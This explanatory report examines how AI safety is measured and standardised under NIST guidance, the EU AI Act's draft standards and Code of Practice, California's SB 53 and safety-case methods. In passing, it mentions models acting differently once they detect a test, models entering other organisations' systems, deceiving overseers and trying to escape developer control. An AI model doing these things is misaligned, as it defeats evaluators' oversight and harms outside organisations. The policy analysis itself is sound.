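NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no score that a model must reach. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and calls the practices preliminary. It asked the public when other kinds of evaluation are more useful, and plans guidance on some of them. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton, draws on their work on the reliability of agents. An agent's average score doesn't show how consistent it is. An agent that completes 90% of tasks might complete the same nine out of ten every time, or it might fail at any task one time in ten. In the second case, its chance of completing the same task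 ten times in a row is 35%.

NAAIMES (2026), published in July by an international network of government AI institutes, gives similar advice. It covers how to run existing evaluations but not how to build them or interpret the results. It also omits attempts to break a model's safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents. A decision to release a dangerous model would probably depend most on these omitted topics.

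### Standard methods without a pass mark

Supporters of such guidance can reply that a standard doesn't need a pass mark to be useful. A thermometer standard lets doctors compare readings even if it doesn't define a fever. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by experts from several countries and companies, recommends that governments coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. It also recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment, but coordinated evaluations can help without agreement on those thresholds.

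A reporting standard for these tests could require evaluators to name the model version, describe the tools and prompts, and state how many separate scenarios and repeats they ran. It could also require them to report a confidence interval, the hours spent on elicitation, and the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test. An auditor could check all of this against the records. If a laboratory reported 3,000 clean trials but had run only 100 separate scenarios, the auditor could point this out without judging whether the model was safe.

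Computer security has moved in a similar direction. In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends a report which argues that benchmarks don't work for measuring AI security. According to that report, software security spent 30 years moving from testing finished products by attacking them towards setting standards for how companies work. AI will probably need the same sort of assurance, according to the report, but even this won't provide a "security meter".

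The reply is convincing for statistics and reporting. It is weaker for misalignment, because even a perfectly documented test is misleading if the model detected that it was being tested. Customers and officials may also mistake compliance for proof of safety, especially where a law requires developers to test but doesn't specify an acceptable result.

Standard reports would still fix one practical problem with elicitation, which is that "We found no dangerous capability" could mean an afternoon of prompting or six months of work by specialists. Cryptographers have asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks for the same reason. An evaluator who reports 400 hours of work and the methods and tools used gives the next evaluator a specific effort to improve on, though the developer may replace the model within the year.

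## What the European Union and the United States have written into AI standards

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI before researchers have agreed on how to measure its safety. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models, in 2025. Both laws impose broad duties, such as managing risk, and leave the technical detail to standards or to the companies. If nobody knows how to measure what a law is meant to protect, the people who write that detail can delay, guess at a number, or describe a procedure for companies to follow. In Europe they have mostly delayed and then described procedures.

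### How the AI Act relies on standards

Most of the Act's detailed rules apply to high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage the system's risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this wording whether the software may misjudge one applicant in 20 or one in 2,000.

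Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from the European standards body CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. A joint committee writes each draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials then compare the finished standard with the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

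From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's formal request to the standards bodies lists Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. A provider may ignore the standards but must then show in some other way that it complies.

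Most companies will probably treat the standards as the real rules, so it matters who can read and influence them. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission in November, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of one draft, costs at least €173.40, while anyone can download the ML-KEM standard for free.

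### Why the standards ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, noted in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because many kinds of organisation, including small businesses and civil-society groups, have to agree. The committee couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. Adam Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act.

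In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC began allowing committees to skip the formal vote on a draft that won enough support in its public enquiry, and to leave any comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure "exceptional and temporary". A month later the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes as "long-overdue standards". The draft on quality management then failed to win enough support in its enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a trade union publication, so it had to go to a formal vote.

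Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) and iTeh's *AI Risk Management* give the later dates for two of the standards.

| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public enquiry began | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Publication | July 2026 | planned for March 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | not yet |

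The enquiry on risk management began almost 15 months after its due date. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts too.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case they never arrived. The amendment that became law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for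 the delay.

Fixed dates seem the better choice, because under the earlier proposal companies that helped to write the standards could have gained time by disagreeing for longer. But if CEN publishes the risk standard at the end of March 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with the first standard, makers of hiring software will have only about five months to adapt.

The contents of the drafts are better evidence of whether AI safety can be measured than the delay, which alone shows little. NIST took more than seven years to standardise ML-KEM, which has an exact definition, and the first AI standard to be finished covers how a company organises its work.

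### Outcomes and processes in the draft on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The table sorts its main clauses.

| Clause | What it covers | Kind of requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 | how the provider sets criteria for acceptable risk | process |
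| 4.5 and 4.6 | a risk management plan and file | process |
| 6 | intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards and estimates of risk | process |
| 8 | test plans, monitoring and test reports | process |
| 9 | choosing measures to reduce risk, and verifying them | mostly process |
| 10 | the overall risk that remains after these measures | outcome, but the provider sets the limit |
| 12 | collecting and acting on information before and after sale | process |

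Clause 10 comes closest to stating an outcome. According to a note in the draft's definitions, checking conformity includes checking that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptability and "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell software that rejects unsuitable job applicants. One allows its software to wrongly reject at most one qualified applicant in 1,000, and the other allows one in 50. Both could document their reasoning, meet their own limit and conform to the draft. The draft does direct providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an auditor could object to an absurd limit, but it contains no figure to compare the limit with. ISO/IEC 24029-2 likewise lets developers of image classifiers choose how large a change the network must withstand.

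The provider's own limit could still be useful. If the second company commits to one in 50 and the true rate is one in ten, anyone with the right data can show that it has exceeded its limit. But outsiders have to know the limit, and the risk management file that contains it normally stays with the company and the authorities. Requiring providers to publish their criteria would make the draft much easier to enforce, and the committee wouldn't have to agree on a number.

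The finished standard on quality management is even further from an outcome standard. In the draft text reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" means compliance with the AI Act's requirements on providers, so a company shows that it complies with the Act partly by having a system for doing so. Smith notes that this meaning surprises people who don't know regulatory quality systems. Smith also counts it as a strength that providers can't pick the controls they like from a list, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001.

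### The ban on "nudification"

The EU has come closer to defining an outcome where the harm is narrow. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amendment defines the first prohibition in detail, mostly with criteria an assessor can check by looking at the image. It covers realistic depictions of intimate body parts or explicit activity, and excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies.

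Because consent isn't visible in a picture, Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew such images from their list of things a model should always refuse. To address this problem, the amendment requires providers of systems intended for such images to build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

The provider of an ordinary image generator breaks the rule only if forbidden pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A second person can test whether a result is reproducible by repeating the prompt. But safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such pictures, so two experts can agree on what the generator produces and still disagree about whether the provider broke the law.

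### Khlaaf's argument about operating domains

Hiring software and nudification apps at least have a known purpose. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that safety engineering can't begin without one. Engineers who build self-driving vehicles first write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate properly. For a shuttle bus, this might be three named streets, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The engineers then list the hazards within that domain, such as a child running into the road, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and work out what the vehicle must do about it.

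A general-purpose model has no such domain. Khlaaf calls assessing its safety "intractable" because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Suppose a model makes up a number in 1% of its answers. An invented number is harmless in a short story but could be fatal when calculating a child's morphine dose. Even if the 1% figure is accurate, neither a novelist nor a hospital can judge from it how much danger they face.

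Khlaaf also warns against borrowing methods from hardware. Pumps wear out at random, so engineers can measure how often pumps fail and plan for it. Software fails systematically, so the same fault recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design. An average failure rate therefore reveals little about which conditions trigger a failure, and attackers look for those conditions.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with aviation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Authorities approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and use, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for land, sea and air. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles isn't evidence that it can safely help to run a military command centre.

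The argument is very strong against any certificate that a general-purpose model is "safe", but weaker against testing models for particular dangers. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will ignore the operating domain stated in the manual, and a hospital that buys the same model to calculate doses can't stop them. Only the developer can reduce this risk for every customer at once. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests, but object when developers present such tests as a safety assessment.

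### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, implementation timeline, 2025).

For a high-risk system, the provider's instructions and advertising define the intended purpose, which works much like Khlaaf's operating domain. The provider writes this definition itself, as a vendor writes its own security target under the Common Criteria, though the risk management draft also requires it to consider foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Act instead presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

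No harmonised standards exist for these duties yet. In the meantime, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories describe in their own safety frameworks which risks they consider acceptable and how they decide. Signing carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, because the 2026 amendment states that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. Developers can still rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

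The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the Code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. According to its summary, a developer must give those people "appropriate resources" and take "appropriate measures" to ensure that they approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. The Commission interprets the commitment based on its wording, context and purpose.

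This work did produce a detailed checklist for one part of the commitment. An auditor can check whether a company has assigned each of four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also requires a "healthy risk culture", which an auditor would struggle to verify.

Even vague duties can give officials a reason to ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. A company that had never promised to manage such risks could more easily decline to answer.

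### Voluntary guidance and state law in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for developers of large models. The NIST framework comes closest to specifying an outcome in a passage quoted in the profile, which recommends that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when risks are unacceptable. But each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, as under the European draft.

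NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also writes guidance, including a draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, which sets no pass mark.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, secure their model weights, use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

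SB 53 defines harm more precisely than most AI rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law requires developers to explain how they assess the risk and to keep the promises in their frameworks, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident.

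This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises 400 hours of expert testing before each release breaks the law if it stops at 300, while one that promises "testing as appropriate" can hardly break it. Publishing the frameworks reduces the problem, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare them. The computing threshold is easy to check but is only a rough measure of danger, since a developer that trains an equally capable model more efficiently may fall below it.

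### Federal proposals

A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't set a score that a system must reach.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve established companies like Anthropic.

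| Source | Requirement | Kind of requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's framework (voluntary) | decide and document how much risk to tolerate | process |
| NIST's framework (voluntary) | stop if the risk is unacceptable | outcome, but the organisation sets the limit |
| SB 53 | publish a safety framework and follow it | process |
| SB 53 | report critical incidents on time | process |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | take part in government testing | process |
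| Amodei's proposal | risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | process |
| Amodei's proposal | wait before using a much stronger model for AI development | process |
| Amodei's proposal | government power to block risky training | outcome, which officials would judge case by case |

Amodei's waiting period would be one of the easiest of these rules to enforce, because an inspector could compare two dates in the company's records, though somebody would still have to define "much stronger". The power to block training might prevent more harm than anything else in the table, but officials who used it would have to decide whether a risk was low enough without an agreed way to measure it, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report.

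### The case for process standards and safety cases

Supporters of process standards can point out that such standards already work. A regulator who can't define "does not deceive its overseers" can still check whether a developer tested for deception, kept the transcripts and told anyone about the results. Process standards also stay useful for longer than thresholds on tests like ARC-AGI-3, because new models can pass those thresholds within months. The records also help after something goes wrong. Without transcripts it had kept and could search, Anthropic would not have found that its models had entered other organisations' systems.

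A safety case is the most demanding version of this approach. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to manage appointments. The top claim might be that the agent will cause fewer than one dangerous delay per 100,000 appointments. The case could support it with three further claims:

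1. The agent can't cancel an appointment marked urgent. The evidence is a rule in the booking software and a test of that rule.
2. Staff notice within an hour if the agent stops working. The evidence is a series of drills.
3. Staff mark urgent appointments correctly. The evidence is an audit of past records.

A critic then looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, staff may become careless about marking appointments once they think the agent will catch their mistakes. The hospital must answer the objection or weaken its claim.

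Writing down a safety case, like writing down a cryptographic proof, makes it easier to find the faulty assumption if something goes wrong. A safety case also suits a system that nobody can describe mathematically, because a drill or an audit can count as evidence.

### The case that they certify paperwork

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over the term "safety case" and dropped what made it useful. In other industries, the acceptable level of risk comes from outside the safety case. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Elected representatives and regulators then debated such limits, and engineers had to show that their designs met them. On one common scale for safety equipment, a device at the third level may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

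AI companies, by contrast, choose for themselves which risk to assess, what limit to set and what evidence to use. Khlaaf and Myers West cite claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include neither a probability nor a definition of catastrophe. They fear that officials who recognise the vocabulary will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

Even an experienced industry can produce a worthless safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a formality. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The disaster therefore supports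 the use of competent, independent reviewers as much as it counts against safety cases.

The demand for numerical limits is harder to meet than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Nuclear engineers could draw on measured failure rates for valves and pumps. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model will try to escape its developer's control, so a company required to state a probability would have to invent one. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that a developer who can't estimate the risk shouldn't put the model in charge of anything critical. That argument is persuasive for weapons systems and power stations, but less helpful for a chatbot that a billion people already use.

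The paperwork objection is most convincing when a company's own interests define the risk. NIST's framework lists transferring a risk as a possible response, along with reducing, avoiding or accepting it. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits has transferred its own risk, but the people its product might injure are no safer. The European draft avoids this problem by stating that it isn't for managing risks to organisations.

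### Where experts disagree about managing frontier risks

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys the disputes at each stage of risk management, from planning to reducing risks. It points out that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, and that some newer safety practices may undermine established risk management. It sorts open problems into those where scientists lack a consensus, those where frontier AI conflicts with established frameworks, and those where people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly.

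A standard can help most with poor implementation. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list how people might misuse their systems, and they publish information about intended uses inconsistently. A standard could require organisations to list possible misuses systematically and publish the intended uses, and an auditor could check for both within days.

Existing frameworks define risk in conflicting ways, so a standards committee would have to choose between them, which it could do by vote. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide and leave out responses such as transferring a risk, because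 these don't reduce harm.

A standard can't settle a scientific question by requiring developers to answer it. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the other software around them. If a standard required developers to estimate the probability of each kind of misuse, they would comply, but two competent teams might give figures that differed by a factor of 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers haven't studied it closely enough to identify them.
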